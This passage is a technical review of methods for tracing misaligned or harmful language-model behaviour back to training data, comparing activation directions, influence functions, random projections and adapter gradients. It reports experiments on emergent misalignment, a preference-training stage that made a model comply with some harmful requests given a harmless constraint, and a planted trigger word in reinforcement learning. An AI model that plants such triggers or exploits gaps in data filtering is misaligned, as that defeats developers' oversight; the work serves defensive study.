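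They also tried a dataset that nobody had deliberately corrupted, a collection of human-written conversations of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same ability to follow instructions. The vector filter was the best method on this dataset, though all these scores are low on a scale of 0 to 100.

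Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, provide a little evidence about ranking within the flawed examples. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats, removed the 6,000 highest-scoring examples and retrained:

| Ranking method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
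| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations caused by fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe (a direction fitted to contrasting answers) | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 5,837 | 0% |

The activation-shift method removed fewer bad examples than influence functions did but left half as much misalignment, so it may have found the more damaging ones. A language model that read the examples did better than any direction, which suggests that a developer may not need attribution when the flaws are this visible.

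A known direction also can't help if no small group of examples is responsible for the behavior. Rosser and Lee tried to filter out ordinary chatbot habits, such as bold formatting and telling users their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing any method's top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones.

### A harmful behaviour that nobody planted

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a flaw in the open model OLMo 2 7B. The last stage of its training was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the accepted answer in a pair over the rejected one. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with some of them if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

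They generated 150 prompts that triggered this behaviour. For each prompt, they took a harmful answer from the DPO model and a harmless one from the earlier model, and ran both through the earlier model. The direction was the average difference between the two answers' activations at layer 20. They likewise represented each training pair as the activations on the accepted answer minus those on the rejected answer, and scored the pair by the cosine between this difference and the direction. This method is close to projection difference, but uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own.

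They then removed the highest-scoring of the 378,341 pairs, or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and reran the DPO stage. Without either change, 7.63% of answers to the test prompts were harmful.

| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradient features | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
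| Direction in activations | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Language model rating toxicity | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

Removing 30,000 pairs selected with the direction cut the harmful rate by 63%, and switching them cut it by 78%. The gradient baseline, which used the projected adapter gradients of Xia and colleagues, did clearly better than the direction when 3,000 pairs were removed but clearly worse when 30,000 were. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the direction and $320 with gradients.

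Xiao and Aranguri suspect that gradient scores become noisy for training examples that are less similar to the target. That fits the arithmetic above, in which shared style can easily outweigh the shared push along one direction. But the experiment is also noisy. The confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs, and removing random pairs gave rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. Switching 30,000 random pairs also cut the rate by 35%, so the ranking accounts for only part of the 78% cut. The direction's lead at 30,000 removals is probably real, but the results don't show that it is better in general.

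They also kept the 150 difference vectors separate and scored each training pair by its best match among them. Removing 30,000 pairs this way left 4.52% of answers harmful, compared with 2.86% for the averaged direction. They then used the rankings to choose four of the 20 models that had written the training answers, and removed all data involving those four. This time the separate vectors did better, leaving 1.17% of answers harmful compared with 2.33% for the average. So it isn't clear that one direction captures this behaviour better than many.

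This case is also easier than emergent misalignment in that the training data openly contained the behaviour. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request.

### Keeping the input factor

The low-compute scores leave out a · xₜ, the part of the coordinate that depends on the input. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, keep similar information about the input. They describe each example by two vectors joined end to end. The first, a rough counterpart of xₜ, is the activations at the last token of the prompt. The second, a rough counterpart of gₜ, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer. They score a training example by the cosine between its joined vector and that of a harmful answer.

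The inner product of two weight gradients, g xᵀ and g′x′ᵀ, is (g · g′)(x · x′), so two examples must match in both g and x to get a high score. Concatenating g and x instead gives the sum g · g′ + x · x′, so a strong match in one can make up for a weak match in the other.

Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples into 4,750 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Between 98% and 100% of the 100 examples their method ranked highest were harmful, compared with 43% to 56% for Xia and colleagues' gradient method. Using both vectors worked better than using either alone, which is some evidence that the input factor is informative.

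This is weak evidence about influence. The harmful examples began with harmful requests, so activations on the prompt alone would reveal a lot about which examples were harmful. The researchers also didn't retrain without the examples they found. A method can find bad examples without finding the most damaging ones. In a half-good, half-bad mixture, Paulo and colleagues found that a harmfulness classifier had an AUC (the chance that a random bad example scores above a random good one) of 0.9998, while influence functions had 0.9171. Yet filtering by influence changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with the classifier.

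### Where the direction comes from

All these methods need a direction before they can score anything. That direction may have to come from a misaligned model, which a developer investigating why their model went wrong already has. Someone screening data before training has no such model, but could borrow a direction from a model trained on different data. This may work between similar datasets, since Nadaf found that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had moved in nearly the same direction in activation space. The evidence on whether advice and code share a direction is mixed.

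Contrasting prompts avoid the circularity because they need only the original model. Nadaf used such prompts to extract a persona subspace, and also extracted separate subspaces from prompts in four unrelated domains, including code. These subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 expected by chance, so the subspace doesn't depend heavily on the subject of the prompts.

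The user still has to choose a trait, but the choice may matter less than it seems because directions for different traits are related. Nghiem and colleagues found that the directions for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and corrigibility (accepting correction) tended to point the same way, and away from those for sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence. The pattern was weakest in Qwen.

Directions derived from prompts only partly match those found in misaligned models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a search for features that differ between the original Qwen2.5-7B and a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The main misalignment feature had a cosine of 0.17 with a persona vector for toxicity. That is about ten times the value expected by chance, but only 3% of either one's squared length lies along the other. Earlier work had found cosines of up to about 0.4.

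A direction taken from activations can match the weights less closely. Nadaf reviews earlier work by Soligo and coauthors in which the average change in a misaligned model's activations had a cosine of only 0.04 with the update from a rank-one adapter. The two changes became more alike in later layers, reaching a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. So replacing b with a vector v from activations can produce a very different score, even if both directions cause misalignment.

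The full version of Concept Influence accounts for this, because J(x′) contains the effect of every earlier weight on the activation along v. Setting M to the identity discards that information, which may be partly why the faster methods did badly on mathematics. The full version has its own circularity, though, because Kowal and colleagues took v from contrasting prompts but chose the texts x′ from the fine-tuned model's most evil answers. Only the faster methods work from the original model alone.

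For ranking by activations, directions from contrasting examples have done at least as well as directions from changed models. In Rosser and Lee's test, the probe fitted to contrasting answers left less misalignment than the direction from the fine-tuned model's shift in activations, but the two methods also differed in other ways. Xiao and Aranguri made a cleaner comparison by computing their direction in two ways. When they took the activations for both answers from the earlier model, adding the direction to that model made 29% of its answers harmful. The figure was 19% when they took the harmful answer's activations from the DPO model instead.

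The evidence is less encouraging for weight gradients. Nadaf found that in models that were already misaligned, only 0.3% of the weight change lay within the persona subspace. Nadaf then built an eight-dimensional subspace in weight space from the updates of three misaligned models. Updates from ordinary fine-tuning were about a hundred times more concentrated in this subspace than expected by chance, but preventing a new run from moving along it only reduced misalignment from 22.6% to 20.9%.

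That experiment is close to removing b aᵀ from an ordinary run's gradients, and the result suggests that training doesn't need the known weight-space directions. But if gradient descent takes another route only when the usual one is blocked, the coordinates could still identify which examples pushed an unblocked run along the usual route. Movement along known directions can also cause a substantial share of the effect. Another of Nadaf's runs kept only the part of the gradient inside the persona subspace and still reached 11.5% misalignment, compared with 26.7% for the full gradient.

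Contrasting prompts can't supply a full weight-space direction b aᵀ, because a comes from training. But a rank-one adapter takes little compute to train, so a developer could fit one to a suspect dataset, check whether it misaligns the model, and score the examples against it before starting the main run. The adapter would also learn whatever else the examples have in common, such as being written in Python. Scoring some secure code against the same adapter would show how much these shared features contribute to the scores.

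## Whether random projection loses a single direction

A developer who has b and a from a rank-one adapter can compute every example's coordinate exactly, without random projection. Stored gradient features are for a team that hasn't yet decided which behaviour to explain. On the sceptical reading, these features should contain little of the misalignment direction.

That prediction is wrong for a dense random projection, which keeps part of every direction and adds noise. The amount of noise depends on the number of rows in the projection matrix, not the number of weights in the model. But many attribution tools use compressions that need less compute, and some of these can drop a direction completely.

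### Signal and noise in a dense projection

In a dense Gaussian projection, the entries of the m-row matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution. Take two gradients u and v, each scaled to length one, with cosine c. Each row r of the matrix turns them into two numbers, r · u and r · v. Both numbers have variance one and their correlation is c, so their product is c on average, with a variance of 1 + c². The projected inner product is the average of m such products, which gives

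mean = c, standard deviation = √((1 + c²)/m)

*Sign-Full Random Projections* (Li, 2018) gives this formula and adds that taking the cosine of the projected vectors lowers the standard deviation to about (1 − c²)/√m. When c is small, both standard deviations are close to 1/√m.

The formula depends on the two gradients only through their cosine. Random projection therefore affects a cosine of 0.03 in the same way whether both gradients lean slightly towards misalignment or both concern Python. In either case, the similarity is detectable only if 0.03 is large compared with the noise.

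Suppose a training gradient has a component of 0.1 along the misalignment direction, a target gradient has a component of 0.3, and the two are otherwise unrelated. Their cosine is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The projection's noise is 0.063 with 256 rows, 0.031 with 1,024 and 0.011 with 8,192. The signal is therefore about half the size of the noise with 256 rows and nearly three times as large with 8,192.

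Averaging many targets strengthens the signal. For example, 100 harmful answers might have gradients that each have a component of 0.3 along the direction and are otherwise independent. Their average keeps the 0.3, but the rest shrinks from a length of 0.954 to about 0.095. After rescaling to length one, the average has a component of about 0.95 along the direction and a cosine of about 0.095 with the training gradient. With more targets, the cosine approaches 0.1, the value the developer would get by projecting the known direction b aᵀ and using it as the target.

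The table gives the AUC for ranking a training example with this component above an unrelated example that has none of it.

| Rows | Noise | AUC, one target | AUC, 100 averaged targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.063 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 8,192 | 0.011 | 0.97 | above 0.999 |

A high AUC isn't enough if only a few examples are responsible. Among 6,000 unrelated examples, the largest noise value is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, which is 0.12 with 1,024 rows and 0.04 with 8,192. If 20 examples out of 6,000 carry a signal of 0.095, some unrelated examples with large noise values will rank among the top at 1,024 rows. At 8,192 rows, the 20 should rank highest.

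These figures are too pessimistic when the training examples resemble one another, as 6,000 coding exercises do. A ranking depends only on differences between scores, and similar gradients get similar noise. For two training gradients with a cosine similarity of 0.5, the noise in the difference between their scores is about √(1/m), compared with √(2/m) for unrelated ones.

The 256-row figure also overstates the noise for Paulo and colleagues, who kept 256 numbers for each module rather than for the whole model. A model with 32 layers and seven adapted matrices in each has 224 modules. If the gradient has the same length in all of them, the noise in the total falls from 0.063 to about 0.004, because the errors in different modules are independent. A misalignment direction that runs through all the modules would stand out clearly.

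A direction inside a single module would be lost in the noise. If both gradients have the same components as before, but measured within that module's share of the gradient, the signal in the total is 0.03/224, or about 0.00013, far below the noise of 0.004. Scoring that module alone brings the signal back to 0.03, against noise of 0.063. So rank-one runs that train one layer are a hard case for whole-model features, and ordinary runs, which change many layers, may be easier.

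### Components that every target shares

Averaging over targets reduces only the components that differ between them. The components they share remain, and a random projection preserves those as well as it preserves the misalignment direction.

Suppose every target gradient also has a component of 0.5 along a "style" direction, such as the one for short English paragraphs, and the training gradient has a component of 0.2 along it. For a single target, misalignment contributes 0.03 to the cosine and style contributes 0.10. Averaging 100 targets and rescaling raises these to about 0.05 and 0.17. The noise now matters less, but style still accounts for 77% of the score. Adding rows reduces the noise further without changing that share.

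Style distorts the ranking only when its amount varies across training examples, for instance when some are prose and others are code.

The remedy is a contrastive target, like the one Paulo and colleagues built from harmful and harmless answers. It works equally well on stored features because projection is linear, so projecting the difference between two gradients gives the same result as subtracting their projections. A team can build a contrastive target from stored features as long as it kept the projection matrix or the random seed that generated it.

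### When the signal is weak before any projection

If a projected score fails, the projection is an easy thing to blame. Two experiments found failures that it didn't cause.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning. Early in training, some responses earned a bonus if they contained the made-up word "QZXBT", and the model learned to produce it when a prompt contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal compressed each full gradient to 65,536 numbers with a CountSketch, which puts each weight's gradient in a random bucket, gives it a random sign and adds up each bucket. The noise at that size is about 0.004.

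The gradient from the trigger tokens alone had cosines of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 with the target in three training runs, far above the noise. But ranking whole responses by direction, after correcting for fluency, gave AUCs of 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63. The second model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53 on a fresh sample of its responses. The trigger occupied a few tokens of a long response, and the other tokens outweighed it when Nautiyal summed the gradients from all tokens. Insecure code could have the same problem, since a vulnerability may be a single line in a long program.

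The 0.004 noise level depended on the large sketch. Nautiyal calculates that projecting to 128 dimensions would have added noise of about 0.09, which is comparable to the token-level signal.

The target also has to come from the right context. When Nautiyal built the target by placing the trigger word at the start of a reply, where the model didn't normally put it, the cosines with the trigger tokens' gradient were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. For emergent misalignment, this favours using harmful answers that the fine-tuned model wrote over ones that a researcher composed.

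Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested uncompressed gradients on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. When they paraphrased 988 fine-tuning examples, each paraphrase's gradient was compared with those of five similarly worded candidates, and it was closest to its original's in 99.3% of cases. When they paraphrased only the prompts and let the model write new answers, accuracy fell to 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. A projection can at best reproduce the full gradient's cosines, so adding rows to the projection would not have improved this result. The test measures recognition, not influence, but attribution for emergent misalignment also starts from answers the model wrote, which resemble the training data even less.

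### Projecting inputs and outputs separately

Dense projection is accurate but expensive. For a model with 8 billion weights and about 4,000 rows, Choe and colleagues put the size of the projection matrix at 128 TB. Their method, LoGra, reduces this to about 1 GB by using two small matrices for each layer. One projects the layer's inputs xₜ and the other projects the output derivatives gₜ:

P_out G P_inᵀ = Σₜ (P_out gₜ)(P_in xₜ)ᵀ

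With 32 rows in each small matrix, this method stores 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per layer. The two small projections happen first, so the full gradient never has to be held in memory.

Two-sided projection is also unbiased, so no fixed direction disappears on average. But 32 by 32 can be much noisier than 1,024 dense rows. For two one-token gradients, the true cosine is the product of an output cosine α and an input cosine β. The sketch estimates each factor separately, from 32 rows, and multiplies the estimates. If U and V are the two estimates, the variance of their product is

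Var(U)Var(V) + β²Var(U) + α²Var(V)

If the inputs match strongly (β = 0.5) and the outputs weakly (α = 0.1), then Var(U) = 1.01/32 ≈ 0.032 and Var(V) = 1.25/32 ≈ 0.039. The three terms are 0.0012, 0.0079 and 0.0004, which add up to 0.0095, so the standard deviation is about 0.10. With a dense projection of 1,024 rows, the standard deviation is 0.03. The true cosine is 0.05, which is half the first standard deviation and larger than the second.

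The middle term contributes most of the variance. When the inputs match well, the score depends mainly on how well the outputs match, which is estimated from only 32 rows. If neither side matched, the variance would be about 1/32 × 1/32 = 1/1,024, the same as for the dense projection. Inputs probably often match well, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

*Faster Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms via Kronecker Products* (2019) reports the same weakness in simulations, where a related fast projection distorted vectors that are products of smaller vectors more than general ones. A one-token gradient and b aᵀ are both such products. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves guarantees for both dense and two-sided projections. To halve the error, the dense guarantee requires four times as many stored numbers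 and the two-sided one requires sixteen times as many, because each side needs four times as many rows.

In practice, a two-sided projection may lose little accuracy compared with a dense one. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) compared the two on a small transformer using the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the actual outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Plain inner products scored 0.597 with the dense projection and 0.586 with the two-sided one, a difference much smaller than the variation between seeds. However, the inner products were summed over many layers and tokens, and errors from separate random matrices partly cancel across layers. A misalignment direction in one layer wouldn't benefit from that cancellation, so the single-layer figures are the safer guide for a rank-one adapter.

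### Compressions that can drop a direction

Noise shrinks with longer features or more targets. But some compressions discard part of the gradient, and averaging cannot recover that part.

LoRIF, the method of Li and colleagues, starts with LoGra's two-sided projection and then compresses each example's result again. It replaces the projected gradient with its closest approximation of rank c. With c = 1, a layer stores two short vectors in place of a whole matrix. Suppose an example's projected gradient is

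3 u₁v₁ᵀ + 1 u₂v₂ᵀ

where u₁ and u₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are v₁ and v₂. If the first term reflects the example's format and the second reflects misalignment, the rank-one version keeps the first term and sets the misalignment component to exactly zero. The misalignment term holds 10% of the squared length here, which is generous compared with the 1% in the examples above.

In real gradients, the misalignment direction will usually overlap a little with the leading term, so some of the coordinate survives, but it may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign if the discarded terms pointed the other way. An example whose gradient is mostly misalignment would keep its coordinate, but one that also has a strong format component would lose it. A ranking could therefore place blatant examples above subtle ones that did as much damage.

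Li and colleagues measured how much of the squared length a rank-one version keeps. It kept 30% to 39% in GPT2-small and OLMo-3-7B, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. They don't attribute the difference to model size alone, since the architecture, data and projection sizes also differed. With c = 4, the figures for the two smaller models rose to between 49% and 68%.

On GPT2-small, truncating to rank one cut the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207 and storage from 2,298 GiB to 17 GiB. LoGra with one-sixteenth of the projection size and no truncation scored about the same, 0.214, but took 144 GiB. Li and colleagues conclude that, for a given amount of storage, it is better to enlarge the projection and keep the rank low. That advice suits ordinary queries, but for a behaviour that lies along one weak direction, a higher rank may be worth the extra storage, because a larger projection doesn't stop truncation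 from removing that direction.

Unlike a dense Gaussian projection, a coordinate mask will probably miss a direction concentrated in a few of the gradient's entries. The fastest option in Hu, Melkonian and colleagues' *GRASS* (2025) is a mask of this kind, which keeps a random selection of entries and ignores the rest. The selection gives a fair sample of a direction spread evenly over all the entries. But keeping 8,192 entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means keeping one in 2,048, so if a direction is concentrated in 100 entries, the chance of keeping even one of them is about 5%.

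The experiments show how much this can vary between models:

| Model | Random mask | Selective mask | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ResNet9) | 0.37–0.42 | 0.37–0.43 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Music transformer | 0.13–0.15 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.29–0.40 |
| GPT2-small | 0.10–0.24 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.12–0.23 |

The selective mask chooses entries that preserve the inner products between gradients. On the music transformer, doubling the random mask from 4,096 to 8,192 entries raised its LDS only from 0.146 to 0.147, while the same change raised the standard projection's LDS from 0.36 to 0.40. On GPT2-small, however, masks did about as well as LoGra. Hu, Melkonian and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain in theory why random masks work so well, so good results on one model are a weak guide to another. The full GraSS method applies a mask and then a sparse random projection, which mixes the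 entries the mask kept but can't recover the ones it dropped.

A non-random selection of weights can fail completely. An early version of Nautiyal's reinforcement-learning experiment built its features from the model's first 65,536 weights, which covered roughly the first 43 rows of the token-embedding matrix. The trigger's tokens were in other rows. The features were long enough for noise of 0.004, but they contained no information about those tokens. Nautiyal discarded every result from that version and switched to the CountSketch.

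Choe and colleagues also offer a non-random version of LoGra, which keeps only the directions along which a layer's inputs vary most and those along which its output derivatives vary most. The misalignment direction may well be among these if all 6,000 examples push along it, but if 50 harmful examples are mixed into a million ordinary ones, it probably isn't, and the projection removes it. In Nautiyal's *Traceprop* experiments, this version was slightly less accurate than random matrices even on ordinary queries, with an LDS of 0.629 compared with 0.639.

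Someone who already has a rank-one adapter can easily check both risks. They can inspect the entries of b and a to see whether the direction is concentrated, and compare exact coordinates with those from the compressed gradients on a few hundred examples to see how much of it survives compression.

### How inverse curvature changes the number of rows

All of this concerns plain inner products. Preserving them doesn't guarantee an accurate influence function, because the projection also changes the curvature matrix to be inverted. Hu and colleagues' 2026 theory covers this case. They use F for the curvature matrix, which in their experiments is the average of g gᵀ over the training gradients g, and compare

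gᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g′ with (Pg)ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pg′)

Here λ ≥ 0 is a regularisation constant, added to keep the inverse stable, and P is the projection matrix.

Without regularisation, the projected score is exact for all gradients in the span of the training data if P sends no non-zero vector in that span to zero, which requires at least as many rows as the rank of F. With fewer rows, P sends some non-zero combination of training gradients to zero, and no guarantee of even rough proportional accuracy is possible. The developer's 6,000 examples give F a rank of up to 6,000, so a dense projection with 8,192 rows would be enough and one with 1,024 would not. A million examples could require a million rows.

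Regularisation relaxes this. An eigenvalue of F is the curvature along one direction, and the inverse gives that direction a weight of 1/(eigenvalue + λ). When an eigenvalue is far below λ, the weight is close to 1/λ whatever the eigenvalue is, so the projection doesn't have to preserve it accurately. The requirement then depends on the effective dimension, which counts each direction by how far its eigenvalue exceeds λ:

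d_λ = Σⱼ λⱼ/(λⱼ + λ)

A matrix with eigenvalues 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 has rank 5, but at λ = 1 its effective dimension is only 2.5, the sum of the terms 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01. At λ = 10 it falls to 1.5. In real models the eigenvalues fall quickly, and the effective dimension can be far smaller than the rank.

Hu and colleagues prove that a number of rows proportional to d_λ/ε² keeps the error within ε, measured relative to the sizes of the two gradients, and that a Gaussian projection can't do better in the worst case. In experiments on small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples, a row count of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. If the same held for a fine-tuned language model with an effective dimension of 100, the projection would need 1,000 to 10,000 rows.

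Raising λ to reduce the number of rows makes the projected score a more accurate copy of the regularised influence function, but that function may itself predict retraining less well. Hu and colleagues found that the LDS usually peaked at an intermediate λ. They also cite other work suggesting that low-curvature directions, which regularisation downweights, may matter for predicting the effect of actually removing an example.

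### Leakage from unfamiliar targets

The guarantees so far assume that the target gradient lies in the span of the training gradients, but it usually also has a component perpendicular to that span. In the exact formula, this component doesn't affect any score, because F and its regularised inverse don't mix the span with the directions perpendicular to it. After projection, the component is no longer perpendicular to the training gradients, so it adds noise to the scores.

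Leakage is probably a bigger problem for emergent misalignment than for most attribution tasks. The training examples are Python functions and the targets are answers about revenge or politics, so much of each target gradient may lie outside the span of the training gradients. Leakage would be less of a problem when tracing a coding mistake to coding examples.

Hu and colleagues bound the leakage by a quantity proportional to

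1/λ + 2‖F‖/λ²

where ‖F‖ is the largest eigenvalue. With the eigenvalues in the example above, this is 201 for λ = 1 and 2.1 for λ = 10, so weak regularisation can make leakage much worse. These are worst-case bounds, and in the experiments the leakage fell quickly as the number of rows grew. Averaging targets helps here too, since it shrinks whatever part of the outside component differs from one target to the next.

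### How inverse curvature treats a shared direction

Even with a perfect projection, there is a separate problem: inverse curvature reduces the weight of any direction that many training examples share. If F is the average of g gᵀ over the training gradients g, the curvature along a direction is the average squared component of those gradients along it. The curvature therefore rises, and the weight falls, when more examples have gradients along that direction or when those components are larger.

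The earlier numbers show the effect. Suppose the 6,000 training gradients typically have a component of 0.1 along the misalignment direction and 0.2 along the style direction. Suppose one example also has a component of 0.9 along a detail that no other example contains, such as an unusual library name, and the target overlaps with that detail by 0.01. Set λ = 0.001, and assume that the three directions are eigenvectors of F. The scores for this one example are:

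| Direction | Curvature | Weight | Plain contribution | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.01 | 91 | 0.030 | 2.7 |
| Style | 0.04 | 24 | 0.100 | 2.4 |
| One-off detail | 0.0001 | 881 | 0.009 | 7.9 |

Style contributes the most to the plain inner product. Inverse curvature improves on this by reducing style's contribution to about the same size as misalignment's. But it also gives the one-off detail nearly ten times the weight of the misalignment direction, so a tiny overlap in that detail accounts for most of the score. Misalignment makes up about a fifth of the total in both columns.

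Averaging over targets fixes much of this. If 100 targets overlap with the one-off detail in random directions, the average overlap falls from 0.01 to about 0.001, and the weighted contribution falls from 7.9 to 0.8. Misalignment then makes up nearly half of the score. Averaging removes the details that differ between targets, and inverse curvature reduces the style they share, so using both works better than using either alone.

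The balance is less favourable when the whole dataset pushes strongly towards misalignment. If the typical component along the misalignment direction were 0.3, the curvature would be 0.09 and the weight 11, less than half the weight of style. This could easily happen in emergent misalignment experiments, where every training example is flawed. The low weight is correct for an influence function, which estimates the effect of removing one example, because that removal changes the trained model very little when thousands of other examples push the same way. But the developer wants to remove a large group of examples at once, and for that purpose the shared push matters more than the weights suggest.

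Choe and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. If each component is measured relative to its typical size in the data, an influence score is a sum that weights all directions with curvature well above λ about equally. A strong misalignment direction then has an advantage over hundreds of others only through the target, which is another reason to build the target carefully.

LoRIF applies the weighting only to the leading directions of its stored gradients. It computes the plain inner product over all directions, divides it by λ, and subtracts a correction for the leading ones. This step doesn't delete any directions, unlike the rank-one truncation. A misalignment direction outside the leading group keeps a weight of 1/λ, which is close to correct if the curvature along that direction is low.

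For ordinary queries, inverse curvature usually helps, sometimes by a lot. In *Traceprop* it raised the LDS of two-sided features from 0.586 to 0.641. On GPT2-small, Li and colleagues measured an LDS of 0.058 for plain inner products and 0.312 for LoGra, which adds inverse curvature to the same projection. For emergent misalignment, the benefit looks smaller. Paulo and colleagues compared gradient cosines with EK-FAC, a standard approximation to the inverse curvature, and found that EK-FAC was only slightly better at picking examples whose removal changed the misalignment rate. This may be because their contrastive target had already cancelled much of the shared style that inverse curvature would otherwise reduce.

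## What gradients restricted to adapters or chosen layers can see

The alternative to random projection is to compute the gradient for only some of the weights, usually those of a LoRA adapter or a few chosen layers. Whether the gradient still captures the misalignment direction depends on which weights are used and, for an adapter, on what it has already learned.

### Two gradients for one update

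Write the adapted matrix as W + sBA, where s is the adapter's scale factor, and let G be the gradient with respect to that whole matrix. The chain rule gives the gradients of the two trainable factors:

∇B = sGAᵀ and ∇A = sBᵀG

Substituting G = Σₜ gₜxₜᵀ gives

∇B = s Σₜ gₜ(Axₜ)ᵀ and ∇A = s Σₜ (Bᵀgₜ)xₜᵀ

The gradient ∇B keeps each token's output derivative gₜ in full but reduces its input xₜ to the r numbers in Axₜ, while ∇A keeps the input in full but reduces the output derivative to the r numbers in Bᵀgₜ. The same training example can therefore have very different adapter gradients, depending on the values of A and B.

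### A fresh adapter

In a newly attached adapter, B is zero and A is random, so ∇A is exactly zero and ∇B is the full gradient projected through A's random rows (Zhang, He et al., 2026, *Rethinking Adapter Placement*). When Sun, Zhou and colleagues used gradient size to pick 10% of a fresh adapter's weights, all 2,993,357 of the weights they picked were in B (2026, *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*).

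For two one-token gradients, the inner product of the adapter gradients is

s²(g · g′)(Ax · Ax′)

The output match g · g′ is exact, but the input match is estimated from r random directions, with noise of about 1/√r. This noise is of order 1 for a rank-one adapter and about 0.18 for rank 32. At rank one, Ax is a single number, so two inputs can only agree or disagree in sign. If their true cosine is 0.5, a random A gives them opposite signs a third of the time, which reverses the sign of the score.

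Rank 32 is much better. In the earlier example, two gradients had an input cosine of 0.5 and an output cosine of 0.1, so their true cosine was 0.05, and a two-sided projection with 32 rows on each side had noise of 0.10. A fresh rank-32 adapter has noise of 0.02 because it computes the output match exactly. This advantage mostly disappears if the outputs match strongly and the inputs weakly. Swapping the two cosines raises the adapter's noise to 0.09. Errors from different layers partly cancel, as they do for other random projections.

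So a fresh adapter preserves b, the output half of the misalignment direction, but blurs a, the input half. An adapter used only for attribution doesn't need to be trained, so its user can choose any A. Setting A to the aᵀ from a rank-one run leaves the model unchanged, because B is still zero, and makes bᵀ∇B equal to s times the coordinate bᵀGa.

Someone who doesn't know *a* could choose the directions along which the layer's inputs vary most. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) did this for classification with BERT-base, whose activations have 768 dimensions, in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* Eight random directions capture about 1% of the differences between class averages, while eight chosen from the activations captured up to 84%. It is unclear whether this would work for misalignment, where the directions of greatest variation may mostly reflect format.

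Subedi and colleagues also point out that A learns slowly at first, because its gradient is proportional to B, which starts at zero. In the early part of their classification runs, A's length stayed within 5% of its initial value. If a is still mostly random at the end of a rank-one run, the coordinate along b aᵀ depends partly on the random seed, and two runs with the same b could rank the examples differently. That would weaken the case that the direction helps attribution. However, a long run with a large scale factor may well change the vector a much more, and its direction can change even if its length barely does. A developer can check how much it changed by comparing a before and after training.

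### An adapter trained on the suspect data

Once the adapter has learned something, both gradients are non-zero. For a rank-one adapter, ∇b = sGa and ∇a = sGᵀb, which gives

b · ∇b = a · ∇a = s bᵀGa

The adapter gradient therefore contains the exact coordinate twice. For higher ranks, the inner product of B and ∇B equals s times the inner product of G with the whole update BA.

Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, gives a formula for everything else that the adapter gradients contain. They determine the projection of G onto the tangent space, which consists of the directions in which small changes to B and A can move the product BA:

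Π_B G + GΠ_A − Π_B GΠ_A

Here Π_B = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ projects onto the columns of B, and Π_A = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹A projects onto the rows of A. The remainder, (I − Π_B)G(I − Π_A), has no effect on either adapter gradient.

The earlier two-token example, with b = (1, 0) and a = (0.6, 0.8), has a gradient with four components:

| | Along a | Perpendicular to a |
|---|---|---|
| Along b | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Perpendicular to b | 1.6 | −1.8 |

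The adapter gradients contain the coordinate, −0.7, and the two components that share either b or a with it. They omit the −1.8 component, which shares neither. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, they omit nearly all of the 16.8 million dimensions, because a rank-one adapter's tangent space has only 8,191. At rank 32, the tangent space has about 261,000 dimensions, or 1.6% of the total.

The part of the gradient that the adapter misses matters less if the adapter made the model misaligned. A small training step on the adapter can move BA only within the tangent space, so the missing part couldn't have changed the model at that step. The tangent space changes during training, which is a reason to take gradients at several saved versions of the model. If full fine-tuning made the model misaligned, the missing part could be most of what matters.

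Results from Yu and colleagues show how easily the adapter could be blamed for failures with other causes. They used LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, such as a new function that always returns the same value, and took gradients on the trained adapters. One dataset had 50 facts, 50 documents about each, and distractor documents in the same format as the test questions. Plain inner products between gradients retrieved only 1% of the relevant documents.

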